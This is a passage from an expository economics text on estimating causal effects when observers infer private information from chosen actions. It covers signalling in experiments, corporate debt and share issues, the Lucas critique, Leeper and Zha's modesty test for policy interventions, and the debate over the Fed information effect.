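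Both methods selected farmers by chance, so the experiment varies how easily people could see this and does not compare chosen with imposed actions. Even after a public lottery, only about 20% of farmers could explain the selection perfectly. In computer villages, 12.5% of selected farmers and 5.5% of unselected ones clearly referred to chance in their answers, and some thought that the organisers had picked people for their personal characteristics. Participants may therefore see a draw that a researcher calls random as somebody's decision, which would weaken any comparison between random draws and deliberate decisions.

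### A checklist for running the test

- Keep the payoffs identical in both conditions. A threatened sanction, for example, changes what people gain by cooperating and may also reveal bad intentions. Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *When Punishment Fails*, designed an experiment to separate these two influences.
- Give the actor options that differ clearly. Falk and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies found little because the first player could only be more or less kind, and could not do any harm.
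- Let responders watch the random device, then ask them at the end how they think the action came about. Analyse everyone as assigned, and report separately how many understood.
- Make the device select each action as often as people do, and tell responders in both conditions the frequencies. Otherwise they may be reacting to an unusually harsh or generous device.
- Ask every actor for a choice before deciding at random whether to override it. The recorded choices show whether people in the two conditions differ, as the votes did for Dal Bó and colleagues.
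- Give participants the same roles and the same information about those roles in both conditions, and don't deceive them about who is acting.
- Include a group in which nobody acts and no draw takes place, and report average responses for each group as well as the gaps. Without those averages, Hnilo could not have traced the difference to the unselected farmers.
- If responders state their reactions in advance, have some others respond to an action that has actually happened, and check that the gap is similar.
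- Plan the sample around independent people or groups, not the number of decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 64% against 33%, the test needs about 40 responders in each condition. If the true difference is half as large, it needs about 160.

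## Using data on randomly assigned actions to guide a deliberate choice

Suppose a trade association runs a trial in which a public coin toss decides whether each bargainer replies promptly or a week late. The other side infers nothing from a publicly randomized delay, so the trial correctly finds that a random delay has no effect on offers. A patient negotiator who relies on this result will reply promptly to save the $20,000 cost of waiting. But if she chose to reply late, she would get an offer $61,000 higher, so following the trial costs her about $41,000.

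*Causality in Econometrics* (Imbens, 2022), a Nobel lecture, traces the study of causal effects to two traditions. Statisticians began with experiments that assign treatments by chance, while early econometricians studied people who choose what to do. Both groups now use notation that gives each person one potential outcome with the treatment, Y(1), and one without it, Y(0). This works for a fertiliser, but it gives the negotiator only one outcome for "late", and the offer she receives depends on whether the other side thinks she chose to be late. She needs an outcome that depends on both the action and what observers believe.

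### The ideal experiment as a hidden shock

Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson (2020), in *The Commensurability Problem*, ask what researchers can learn about the effect of one party's behaviour on another's. They write the observer's response as r(T, π), where T is the action (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and π is the observer's belief about the actor's type. If π₁ is the belief after the action and π₀ the belief after its absence, then

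total effect = r(1, π₁) − r(0, π₀)

direct effect = r(1, π₁) − r(0, π₁)

informational effect = r(0, π₁) − r(0, π₀),

and the direct and informational effects add up to the total effect.

In their ideal experiment, a shock changes the action, and the observer sees the action but not the shock. If a government sees a bigger crowd than usual and does not know that something trivial brought people out, it has to consider that more citizens may be angry. It therefore responds as it would to a protest driven by real anger. The hidden coin that delayed the negotiator's reply was an experiment of this kind.

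Researchers seldom have such a shock. Those who study protests often use the weather as an instrumental variable, a variable that changes the action and is related to the outcome only through the action. Rain keeps people at home, so a researcher can divide the resulting change in the government's response by the change in protest and call the result the effect of protest. But the government can see the rain too. The weather then has a second causal path to the response, through the government's interpretation of the crowd, so it no longer meets the definition of an instrument.

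### Protests in good and bad weather

A small model in the article shows how much this matters. A group of citizens is either angry or mild, with equal probability. The cost of protesting is low or high, also with equal probability. An angry group always protests, and a mild group protests only when the cost is low. Let the government's concessions be

response = 1 × (protest) + 3 × P(angry),

so a protest has a direct effect of 1, and the rest depends on the government's belief.

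If the government cannot see the cost, its belief after a protest is

P(angry | protest) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3,

and it responds with 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3. If nobody protests, the group must be mild, and the response is 0.

If the government can see the cost, it learns nothing about the group's type from a protest when the cost is low, because both types protest. Its belief stays at 1/2 and it responds with 2.5. When the cost is high, only an angry group protests, so the government responds with 4 if there is a protest and 0 if there isn't.

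| | Average response, low cost | Average response, high cost | Difference | Effect per protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government cannot see the cost | 3 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Government sees the cost | 2.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column is the difference divided by 0.5, because a low cost raises the probability of a protest from 0.5 to 1. The citizens behave the same way in both rows, but the estimate is 3 when the cost is hidden and 1 when it is visible.

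The visible design gives exactly the direct effect here because the informational effects cancel. When the cost is low, the government's belief is 1/2. When the cost is high, the belief is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so it also averages 1/2. The cancellation depends on the response being proportional to the belief. If the response instead rises with the square of the belief, the hidden design gives 1 + 3 × 4/9, or about 2.33, while the visible design gives −0.5. A researcher using the visible design would then conclude that protests backfire, although both the disruption and the news of public anger make this government concede more.

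A government's response to a crowd may also depend on how angry it thinks people are. Suppose its belief has a weight of 3 during a protest and 1 otherwise. The direct effect of a protest is then 1 if the government is certain the group is mild, but 1 + 2 × 2/3, or about 2.33, if it puts the probability of anger at 2/3. The visible design still gives 1.

In the original version of the model, neither estimate measures what an angry group would gain by marching in visible rain. Marching would bring a response of 4 and staying at home would bring 0, so the effect is 4. The estimate of 1 comes from comparing days when marching is easy with days when it is hard, and no group chooses between those.

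### When a real study recovers one of these effects

Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson call a real study commensurate with the ideal experiment if both give the same value for almost every prior belief and almost every pair of shocks, which rules out coincidental agreement.

According to the theorem on total effects, a study recovers the total effect if and only if the action is a sufficient statistic for the observer's information about the actor's type, meaning that once the observer knows the action, nothing else it knows would change its belief about the type. This condition fails when the observer is a government that also sees the weather.

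The theorem on direct effects covers observers who do know more than the action. A study then recovers the direct effect if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The informational effect within the study is zero for almost every pair of shocks.
2. The response is additively separable, so that r(T, π) = r₁(T) + r₂(π). The direct effect of the action is then the same whatever the observer believes.

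They doubt that studies of protest and weather meet either condition. A government is likely to treat a protest differently if it already thinks the public is furious.

Close elections are a more promising case. Researchers compare districts where a woman narrowly beat a man with districts where she narrowly lost, and count how many women stand for office afterwards. Potential candidates can see the vote totals, and would infer about the same level of prejudice among voters whether a woman got 50.1% of the vote or 49.9%, so the comparison removes the informational effect. If the response is also separable, the comparison isolates the direct effect of having a woman in office, who might act as a mentor, for example. In a 2014 study of this kind, David Broockman found no effect on later candidacies. On this analysis, his result is at most evidence against a direct effect. A woman's victory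 could still encourage others by changing their view of the voters.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín's 2017 study of American bombing in Vietnam seems to recover the total effect. An algorithm scored each hamlet, and because the scores were rounded, nearly identical hamlets received very different amounts of bombing. The insurgents could not see the rounding, so they presumably drew the same conclusions about American resolve as they would have from any other bombing.

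Both theorems concern exact equality, and neither gives the size of the error when a study fails its conditions. If observers learn little from an action, or care little about what they learn, a study with a visible shock may still estimate the total effect closely. There seems to be no published rebuttal of either theorem.

### Debt that firms choose and debt that taxes induce

Hennessy and Chemla describe the same problem in corporate finance. They distinguish the partial causal effect, which is the direct effect alone, from the total causal effect, which also includes changes in beliefs. They argue that standard instruments recover the partial effect, while a finance director usually needs the total effect.

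Hennessy and Chemla's main example is based on a 2005 study by Carlos Molina, in which the estimated harm of debt to a firm's bond rating was three times as large with an instrument as with a method that ignored the fact that firms choose their debt. They simulated an economy of 2,678 firms in which they knew the true effects. Each firm has a quality Θ that outsiders cannot see. Its cash flow is equally likely to take any value from 0 to Θ, so a firm with debt B defaults with probability B/Θ. Debt brings a tax benefit at a rate τ, which is public and varies randomly between firms, but the owners lose some of their reputation if the firm defaults. The rating is the logarithm of the rating agencies' estimate of the default probability.

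The tax rate is a perfect instrument by the usual standards, since it is random and affects default only through debt. Hennessy and Chemla use it to estimate a slope of 1.036 between the logarithm of debt and the rating, so 10% more debt goes with about 10% more default risk. An ordinary regression, which doesn't correct for firms choosing their debt, gives a slope of 0.011. The slope is also negligible among firms with similar tax rates.

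The ordinary regression gives the right answer for a finance director who is considering more debt. Better firms choose to borrow more, so the agencies treat borrowing as a sign of quality. In equilibrium, their estimate of a firm's quality is k × B, where

k = √(τ² + 4L) − τ

and L measures the loss of reputation. If a firm chooses 10% more debt, the agencies raise their estimate of its quality by 10%. The default probability they calculate is B/(kB) = 1/k, which does not depend on B, so the rating stays the same.

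Agencies do not take extra debt as a sign of quality when a tax rate explains it, because they can see the rate and expect every firm that benefits from it to borrow more. With L = 1/2, as in the simulation, a firm with no tax benefit borrows 0.71Θ and a firm with the highest rate, 1/2, borrows Θ. The second firm's debt and rated default risk are both 41% higher, which gives a slope of 1. The instrument therefore correctly measures what happens when taxes induce a firm to borrow, but a director who relied on it to choose the firm's debt would wrongly expect a downgrade. Extra debt still has a downside for the owners, because it makes default more likely and they bear the loss of reputation.

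The example shows that the two estimates can differ completely, but it doesn't show how much they differ for real firms. Its parameters imply default probabilities between 71% and 100%, which no ordinary bond issuer would have.

It also depends on the analyst and the agencies having the same information. If the agencies knew something relevant that was missing from the data, the ordinary regression would be biased even as an estimate of the total effect. Hennessy and Chemla therefore suggest looking for "invisible instruments", random influences on a firm's choices that outsiders do not notice. A firm could create one by randomly varying when it pays out spare cash or buys back shares. This amounts to the ideal experiment again, but it works only if outsiders think that such randomising never happens. Otherwise they would allow for it, as the other side does when it suspects a faulty mail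 server.

### Share issues and fiscal stimulus

The effect of a chosen action can even have the opposite sign from the effect of an assigned one. Chemla and Hennessy (2020), in *Signaling, Random Assignment, and Causal Effect Estimation*, an earlier working paper, consider a firm with one existing share that sells s new ones and invests the proceeds in projects that return $2 for every $1. If investors believe that its existing assets are worth α, the price p at which they break even satisfies p × (1 + s) = α + 2sp, so

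p = α / (1 − s).

In an imagined experiment, a government randomly decides the number of shares, s, that each firm sells. This number carries no information about the firm's assets, which are worth 1 on average, and the price is 1/(1 − s). When a finance director who knows the value of the assets chooses s, investors take a large issue as a bad sign, because the owners of a firm with valuable assets are reluctant to share them with new shareholders. If the firm can invest at most 1, the equilibrium price becomes 1/√s.

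| New shares per existing share | Price if assigned at random | Asset value investors infer from a chosen issue | Price if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

In the experiment, larger issues go with higher prices. If a director therefore sold as many shares as possible, investors would conclude that the firm's existing assets were worthless.

The published version adds a board that decides whether to allow any issue before the director learns what the assets are worth. The board has no private information to reveal at that stage, and allowing an issue raises the share price because the new projects are profitable. A study comparing nearly identical firms whose boards differed in how likely they were to approve an issue is therefore a good guide for the board. For the director, who later decides the size of the issue, Hennessy and Chemla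 recommend studies of how prices reacted when earlier directors chose issues of various sizes in similar visible circumstances.

Their fiscal example involves a government that knows more than firms do about future growth. It can learn which of two policies does more to stimulate investment by watching a neighbouring economy that switches between them at random. It then plans to use the stronger policy only when it privately expects weak growth. Firms work this out, so the stimulus also tells them that growth will be weak. If Π₁ and Π₂ are the returns to capital under the weaker and the stronger policy, investment rises after the stimulus only if

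Π₂ / Π₁ > (r + δ − μ₂) / (r + δ − μ₁),

where r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the high and low growth rates. With an interest rate of 5%, depreciation of 10% and growth of either 3% or 0%, the right-hand side is 0.15/0.12 = 1.25. A policy that raises returns by 20% would therefore increase investment when a lottery introduces it and reduce investment when the government does.

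The government needs evidence from both random switches and deliberate choices. The random switches show which policy is stronger, but the size of the response depends on firms' beliefs about growth, and the government cannot observe those beliefs. When it chooses a policy deliberately, firms can infer the growth rate from its choice, so the government knows what they believe and can work out how strong each policy is.

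### Evidence from banks and layoffs

The laboratory experiments with dice found a difference between chosen and imposed actions, but such a difference is harder to isolate in real markets. Banks provide a partial test because regulators set minimum capital levels, and a bank that falls short may have to issue shares. *An Examination of Voluntary Versus Involuntary Security Issuances by Commercial-Banks* (Cornett and Tehranian, 1994) found that share prices fell significantly more after voluntary issues than after involuntary ones, as the signalling account predicts. Polonchek, Slovin and Sushka (*Valuation effects of commercial bank securities offerings*) found that share issues depress bank stocks much less than the stocks of non-financial firms, and argue that capital regulation interferes with the information an issue conveys.

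However, Ergungor, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Bank-Seasoned Equity Offers*, could not reproduce the difference between voluntary and involuntary issues. They found none in 239 issues between 1983 and 1999, or in the subset from 1983–1989, the years that Cornett and Tehranian had studied. One explanation they offer is that a bank short of capital can instead slow its growth or switch to assets that require less capital, so investors may still regard selling shares as a choice. The size of the signalling effect in bank share issues is therefore unsettled.

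Employers make a similar distinction between workers whom a firm chose to lay off and workers who lost their jobs because a whole plant closed. In *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991), Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz predicted that laid-off workers would have lower wages and longer unemployment afterwards, because other employers would take the layoff as a sign of low ability. They predicted no difference in wages before the job loss, and US survey data supported all three predictions. A later study, *Layoffs, Lemons, Race, and Gender*, found the pattern only among white men. White women, black women and black men lost more earnings after plant closings than after layoffs. Closings also had substantially worse effects on minorities than on white workers, so closings and layoffs differ in more than what employers infer from them.

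### The case for visible random assignment

Many decision-makers need the direct effect. If a regulator requires every firm to put more outsiders on its board, no firm reveals anything about itself by complying, so the only remaining effect is how outside directors change the firm's operations. A single board that adopts the same reform voluntarily also changes what investors think of the firm. Hennessy and Chemla reviewed finance papers published from 2000 to 2012 and found 185 that relied heavily on instruments, experiments or similar methods. They judged that in 130 of these (70%) the method removed a plausible signalling effect. They call these judgements subjective, and they do not consider the papers mistaken, since a regulator may want exactly the estimate the papers provide.

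The direct effect is also useful to someone whose action will have a visible cause. If a strike shuts down the negotiator's office and the other side hears about it, the trial with the public coin is a better guide than records of deliberate delays.

The strongest argument for random assignment is that confounding can make records of chosen actions misleading. Suppose the other side learns from a credit service how long each firm can afford to wait, and adds $100,000 to its offers to patient firms and nothing to its offers to impatient ones, regardless of when they reply. Since 66% of late repliers and 5% of prompt ones are patient, the average addition is $66,000 for late repliers and $5,000 for prompt ones. The gap in the records is $61,000, the same as when the other side infers patience from the delay, even though replying late now has no effect on any firm's offer.

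The negotiator could tell the two situations apart by looking at individual offers. With the credit service, some bargainers who reply late get $100,000 and others get nothing, while without it they all get $66,000. Real offers vary for many other reasons, so the difference would be less obvious. She would be safest comparing late and prompt replies among bargainers about whom the other side knew the same things beforehand, but to do this she needs to know what the other side knew.

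Share-price reactions have a similar weakness. Firms that sell shares differ from firms that issue bonds, so the average reaction to each does not show how investors would have reacted if a given firm had chosen the other. *Self Selection and Stock Returns Around Corporate Security Offering Announcements* estimates these unobserved reactions with a statistical model of how firms choose, and finds that firms seem to pick the type of financing with the least negative expected reaction. Its estimates suggest that for some firms, financing closer to shares may be preferable to financing closer to debt. A finance director who uses records instead of experiments therefore still has to correct for selection, and the quality of that correction depends on the model of how firms choose.

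### Recent work on strategic agents

Most research on causal estimation with strategic agents does not address what an observer infers from a chosen treatment. *Causal Inference under Incentives* (Harris and Syrgkanis, 2024), an annotated reading list, describes ten works on problems such as patients who do not take their assigned treatment and applicants who change their attributes to get a better treatment. None of the ten is about the observer's inference. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) continues this line of work by studying how to assign treatments when people can manipulate the traits that make them eligible.

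*Sharp bounds for within-household encouragement designs with interference* (2025) distinguishes the effect that opening a bank account has on a man when his wife's decision stays the same from effects that include her best response. She can respond without inferring anything about what kind of person he is.

*Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects in Strategic Equilibrium Systems* (Xiao, 2025) proposes an estimator for agents who choose their own treatments based on what others do. It assumes that the choice of treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, given people's observed traits and the state of the equilibrium. This is a strong assumption when people act on private information, and the method has no variable for what observers believe. Xiao reports less bias than with existing methods in simulations, although an established method did better on average where strategic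 interaction was weakest.

Randomised comparisons can also mislead when no agent interprets another's action, because agents may still respond to its consequences. In *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, Demiroglu (2026) simulated markets in which firms learn by trial and error how much to produce, and subsidised some of them. Subsidised firms produce more, which lowers the price for everyone. In markets with four firms, the effects on profit were as follows.

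| Comparison | Change in profit |
|---|---|
| One firm gets the subsidy and its rivals' subsidies stay as they are | 124.6 |
| Every firm gets the subsidy, compared with none | 45.6 |
| Subsidised firms compared with unsubsidised firms in the same market | 151.5 |

Standard methods made the last comparison, which overstates the benefit because the unsubsidised firms lose 50 each through the lower price. It measures neither the gain to a single firm nor the effect of a general subsidy. Demiroglu could estimate the effect of subsidising every firm to within 10%, but only by varying the share of subsidised firms from market to market and choosing the recipients at random. The simulation uses one set of parameters and very simple learners, so the errors may differ in size in real markets, but their cause should apply wherever an action changes a price that competitors share.

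### Matching the estimate to the decision

| Decision | Estimate that fits | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| An actor with private information chooses, and observers see only the action | Total effect | Random shocks that observers cannot see, or records of chosen actions if observers knew nothing relevant that the records leave out |
| An actor with private information chooses, and observers also see the circumstances | Total effect in those circumstances | Chosen actions in the same visible circumstances |
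| Something outside the actor's control visibly forces the action | Direct effect | Random assignment that observers know about |
| A board decides before it has any private information | Direct effect | Random assignment that observers know about |
| A regulator imposes the action on everyone | Direct effect, including the result of everyone changing at once | Random assignment in which the share of people treated varies between separate markets |
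| A government acts on private information about the economy | Direct effect to rank the policies, total effect to predict the response | Random policy changes, followed by responses to its own deliberate ones |
| The outcome does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the actor | The direct and total effects are equal | Any sound randomised trial |

Separability matters in each row that calls for the direct effect. If the response to an action depends on what observers already believe, a trial gives the right figure only for observers whose prior beliefs are similar to those of the trial's observers. A regulator should also consider whether investors will infer something from the rule itself. They learn nothing about any one firm from a requirement that covers every firm, but they may conclude that the regulator has found a problem in the whole industry.

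The negotiator usually has private information, and the other side usually sees some of her circumstances, such as a public holiday or a pending merger. She should therefore look for earlier bargainers who chose to delay in similar circumstances, and treat the trade association's trial as evidence of what a delay does when nobody infers anything from it. If the trial shows that a forced delay reduces goodwill or lets a rival bidder in, a deliberate delay will probably have the same effect, in addition to the effect of whatever the other side concludes about her patience.

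## Judging when an action is too small to change what others expect

If the negotiator uses records of past delays to plan a new pattern of delays, the other side may notice the pattern and stop reacting in the old way. Central banks have faced this difficulty for decades. Firms and investors study how the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets interest rates, and they act on what they expect it to do next. Economists who advise the Fed have to judge which decisions will look like ordinary variation and which will look like a new decision rule.

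### The Lucas critique

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave several examples of how a new policy rule can change relationships estimated under the old one. One is the link between inflation and output. Suppliers see the price of their own product rise, but they can't tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. Unexpected inflation therefore leads them to produce more:

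output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5% (b = 0.5), and the central bank has long kept inflation near 2%, so everyone expects 2%. In the records, years with 4% inflation will have output 1% above trend. An adviser who extends this pattern would predict that 6% inflation raises output by 2%. But if the bank makes 6% its normal rate, people come to expect 6% and the gain disappears. In Lucas's model, b itself also falls when the general price level becomes more erratic, because suppliers then attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

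The error can be large, and it can go in either direction. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affect investment by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. A temporary credit gives firms a further reason to invest now, before it ends. Lucas calculated the effect of switching on such a credit, as a multiple of the effect of a permanent one:

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ),

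where r is the cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, q is the chance that an absent credit appears next year, and p is the chance that an existing one continues. With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, a credit that lasts one year and returns after about five (p = 0, q = 0.2) has 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5 times the effect. Lucas thought that delays in adjusting investment would probably make the true ratio somewhat smaller.

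He concluded that economists can hope to predict how people will respond to a change of rule if the public has discussed and understood the change. If the government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the new pattern only gradually, and nobody can predict how they will respond while they are learning it.

### A choice for the adviser and a random event for the public

Lucas's approach compares rules as if the government chose one for ever. Several economists, including Thomas Sargent and Christopher Sims, pointed out in the 1980s that this is inconsistent. The public in such a model plans on the assumption that the present rule will last, but the adviser uses the model to ask what would happen if the government changed the rule, which the public thought impossible. If rules can change, people who understand the government would have allowed for that, and their past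 behaviour would already reflect it. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon with showing that Lucas's critique applies to his own approach.

Cooley and his co-authors proposed treating anything that changes unpredictably as a sequence of random variables. The public then has probabilities for all the rules the government might follow, and a policy decision is one draw from that distribution. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) builds on this with a model in which the adviser freely chooses a policy path that the public attributes to chance.

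The adviser can consistently regard a path as a choice while the public regards it as chance, because the two have different information. The reverse happened in the hidden coin example, where chance delayed the negotiator's reply and the other side took the delay for a choice. But the public will keep treating the adviser's choices as chance only if they look like the random variation it is used to, so the adviser needs a way to measure how unusual a path would look.

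### Modest interventions

Leeper and Zha's model economy has two possible rules for the growth of the money supply. Under the first, money grows by about 3% a year on average, and under the second by about 13%. The first rule lasts 30 years on average and the second 10. People see how fast money grows but not which rule is in force, so they use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs about the rule.

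An intervention in this model is a series of monthly deviations from the current rule. Its direct effect is what happens if people remain sure that the rule hasn't changed. If their beliefs about the rule change, this adds what Leeper and Zha call an expectations-formation effect. The total effect is the sum of the two. An adviser with an ordinary linear model can calculate only the direct effect, and so needs to know when that is good enough.

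Let ε(t) be the deviation in month t, measured in standard deviations of the bank's usual unexplained variation. Let C(s) be the effect on some outcome, such as prices, s months after a deviation of one standard deviation. For an outcome K months ahead, the modesty statistic is

Σ C(s) × ε(K − s) / √(Σ C(s)²), summing over s from 0 to K − 1.

The statistic's numerator is the direct effect of the planned path on the outcome, and its denominator is how much that outcome normally varies because of the bank's deviations. If the planned deviations were ordinary random ones, the statistic would fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. In their 2002 working paper, Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if the statistic's absolute value is below 2. In the published version, they require that it not be close to 2.

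When every deviation has the same lasting effect, the statistic simplifies to the sum of the deviations divided by √K. A deviation of two-thirds of a standard deviation in each of 48 months adds up to 32, and 32/√48 is about 4.6. Leeper and Zha report 4.53 for the effect of this path on prices. The whole path is far outside the usual range, even though each monthly step is small enough to pass unnoticed.

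They compared several paths over four years. The last column gives the effect of changed beliefs on output, in the same units as the statistic.

| Path of deviations | Statistic for prices | Statistic for output | Effect of changed beliefs on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 in each of 48 months | 4.53 | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 0.33 in each of 48 months | 2.07 | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 in each of the first 4 months, then none | 5.34 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
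| 0.67 in each of 48 months, with two similar rules | 4.54 | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first row, the change in beliefs cancels the whole gain in output that a linear model would predict. The path in the third row has the same total size, and for a few months people are nearly certain that the rule has changed. But they return to their old belief when the deviations stop, and after four years the episode has little effect on output. A small deviation that persists can therefore undermine a forecast more than a large one that ends quickly.

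The last row shows that the statistic can give a false alarm. Here the rules produce average money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, closer to US experience, and the same long series of deviations hardly changes anyone's beliefs. A high value is therefore a reason to distrust the linear forecast, but not proof that the forecast is wrong.

### What the test implies for Federal Reserve decisions

Leeper and Zha then estimated a model of the US economy from monthly data for 1959 to 1998. In September 1990 the federal funds rate, the Fed's main policy rate, was 8.20%. According to the model, the Fed's usual rule would have produced lower rates over the next four years, so keeping the rate at 8.20% would have required deviations from the rule that grew to more than two standard deviations a month in the final year. The statistic is −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment, so keeping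 the rate constant would have been a drastic intervention.

In early 1994, by contrast, the Fed raised the rate by a full percentage point in four months, and no statistic exceeds 0.53 in size. The increase required only small deviations from the usual rule, the largest about one standard deviation. Whether an action changes expectations depends on how far it is from what observers expected in the circumstances, and doing nothing can differ greatly from what they expected.

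Modest interventions can still have important effects. For the autumn of 1990, Leeper and Zha compared the Fed's actual path, which lowered the rate to 6.91% by January, with a tighter path that raised it to 8.95%. The tighter path is modest, with a largest statistic of −1.49, but it raises the estimated probability of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the probability of inflation below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%.

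These figures show that the Fed's usual options fall within its past range of behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that 2 is the right threshold. Leeper and Zha found that the economy responded to policy in much the same way in different parts of their sample, so either the rule never changed or the changes were too small to detect. The data therefore contain few clear cases of the public losing confidence in a rule, and the evidence linking the statistic to people's beliefs comes mostly from the simulated economy.

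Economists have also applied the modesty test to promises about future interest rates. In some standard models, a fully believed promise to cut the policy rate by four percentage points for two years immediately raises annual inflation by about 50 percentage points, which hardly anyone finds credible. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, found that many of the promises with implausibly large effects fail the test. When he restricted the simulations to modest promises, the effects became much smaller. This is a good reason to distrust the extreme predictions, but it doesn't show what people would do if a central bank made such a promise.

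### Applying the test to other repeated actors

The test requires a record of behaviour long enough to show an actor's usual rule and typical deviations from it. Suppose the negotiator's firm normally replies after four days, with a standard deviation of 1.5 days after accounting for visible circumstances. A six-day reply is then 2/1.5, or 1.33, standard deviations late. If each late reply has the same lasting effect on a counterpart, the combined deviation is 1.33 × √2 = 1.89 after two in a row and 2.31 after three. She can reply late twice and still rely on her records, but a third late reply begins to look like a policy.

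The other side still learns something from a modest delay. In the signalling example, one late reply raised their belief that she was patient from 0.3 to 0.66, and that inference has always been part of how they respond to late replies. A delay is too small to change what they expect if it leaves their belief about her decision rule the same. They will then draw the usual conclusion from it, and the total effect in her records still applies.

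Leeper and Zha acknowledge that the statistic is less reliable when observers already suspect a change. Suppose a counterpart thinks she may have adopted a tactical rule under which replies take seven days on average, again with a standard deviation of 1.5. A six-day reply is 1.95 times as likely under the tactical rule as under the old one.

| Counterpart's initial probability of the tactical rule | After one six-day reply | After six in a row |
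|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 53% |
| 40% | 57% | 97% |

The single reply has the same statistic, 1.33, in both rows, but it barely changes the first counterpart's view and leads the second to think that she has probably become tactical. She therefore needs both her own record and an estimate of what each counterpart already suspects.

The statistic also measures the combined effect of the deviations, not how visible they are. If she replies after one day and then after seven, the deviations are −2 and +2, and the statistic is zero if their effects are equal and lasting. But a counterpart who saw both replies might well wonder what was going on. To catch such cases, she can also check how likely the whole sequence is under her usual rule.

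A one-off action, such as the sale of a family firm, has no usual range to compare it with. Observers have to rely on what other people in that position have done or on what the seller stands to gain. The seller has to use the methods for signalling games to predict how they will interpret the sale.

### Whether markets treat rate changes as news

An interest rate decision can also change what people believe about the economy. If investors think the Fed knows something they don't, they may take an unexpected increase as a sign that the economy is stronger than they thought. Economists call this the Fed information effect. The other side makes the same kind of inference about the negotiator's patience.

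*High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2018) measures how far market interest rates moved in the 30 minutes around scheduled Fed announcements. Prices at the start of the window already reflect public information, so the movement should come from the announcement. The paper compares these surprise movements with monthly changes in professional growth forecasts. A surprise increase of one percentage point went with a rise of about 0.9 points in forecast growth, whereas standard theory predicts a fall. Actual surprises have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 points, so a typical one went with a forecast change of roughly 0.05 points.

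To explain this, Nakamura and Steinsson built a model in which announcements also change beliefs about the natural rate of interest, the real rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. They attribute about two-thirds of the response of real interest rates to these changes in beliefs and one-third to tighter policy. They add that much of the Fed's news would have come out later anyway. The announcement reveals the economy's strength but doesn't cause it, so its causal effect is limited to people learning about that strength earlier.

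Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, argue that the Fed and the forecasters were responding to the same public news. They write the Fed's decision as

interest rate = f(X) + ε,

where X is the state of the economy, f is the Fed's rule and ε is a random deviation. A decision can surprise markets because of ε, because the Fed knows more about X, or because markets have misjudged f. Nakamura and Steinsson's interpretation depends on the Fed knowing more about X. Bauer and Swanson think that markets have often underestimated how strongly the Fed reacts to news that everyone can see.

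This is plausible because forecasters answer the survey in the first days of each month, and the Fed's announcement comes on the 17th on average. A strong employment report between the two dates can raise the forecasts and also lead the Fed to tighten by more than markets expected. Bauer and Swanson reproduced the original estimate for growth, 0.92 (standard error 0.38), from 120 announcements between 1995 and 2014. With 217 observations from 1990 to 2019, the estimate fell to 0.33 (standard error 0.30). When they controlled for economic news, the estimates changed sign and agreed with standard theory.

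The 52 forecasters in the survey panel were asked how they respond to Fed announcements. They generally said they either leave their forecasts alone or lower their growth forecasts after a surprise tightening. The Fed's own forecasts were almost exactly as accurate as the panel's, so the Fed probably had little private information to reveal.

Bauer and Swanson have the stronger case on the forecasts. Nakamura and Steinsson themselves note that comparing a 30-minute surprise with a monthly revision requires a stronger assumption, that nothing else that month affects both. However, Bauer and Swanson's results cover only announcements by the Fed's rate-setting committee, so they don't show what people learn from speeches and press conferences. The dispute also continues. Ai and Hu (2025) have proposed a new model of Fed information and report that its main predictions fit how asset markets react.

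Either explanation complicates the modesty test. The test works best when people hold firm beliefs about the Fed's rule, but if investors have often misjudged the rule, they are still learning it. The negotiator's records may have the same flaw as the forecast data if industry news affects both when she replies and what the other side offers.

### Predicting the effect of a new rule from past shocks

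An adviser can use the modesty test to judge when to stop trusting a forecast, but sometimes also wants to know what a new rule would do. McKay and Wolf (2023) show in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* how to work this out from responses to past deviations, without a full model of the economy.

Suppose a rise in oil prices adds 2 points to inflation this year and 1 point next year, and the central bank's usual rule raises interest rates by 3 points and then 1.5. The adviser wants to know what would happen under a rule that ignores oil prices. Past deviations show that raising this year's rate by one point lowers this year's inflation by 0.2 points. Raising next year's rate by one point, and announcing it now, lowers inflation by 0.4 points this year and 0.2 points next year.

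An older method, which Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses a new surprise each year. The bank unexpectedly cancels this year's increase, then does the same next year. McKay and Wolf instead combine both kinds of deviation at the start, so people know from the first year that neither increase will happen.

| | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 2 | 1 |
| A new surprise each year | 2 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 | 1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 |
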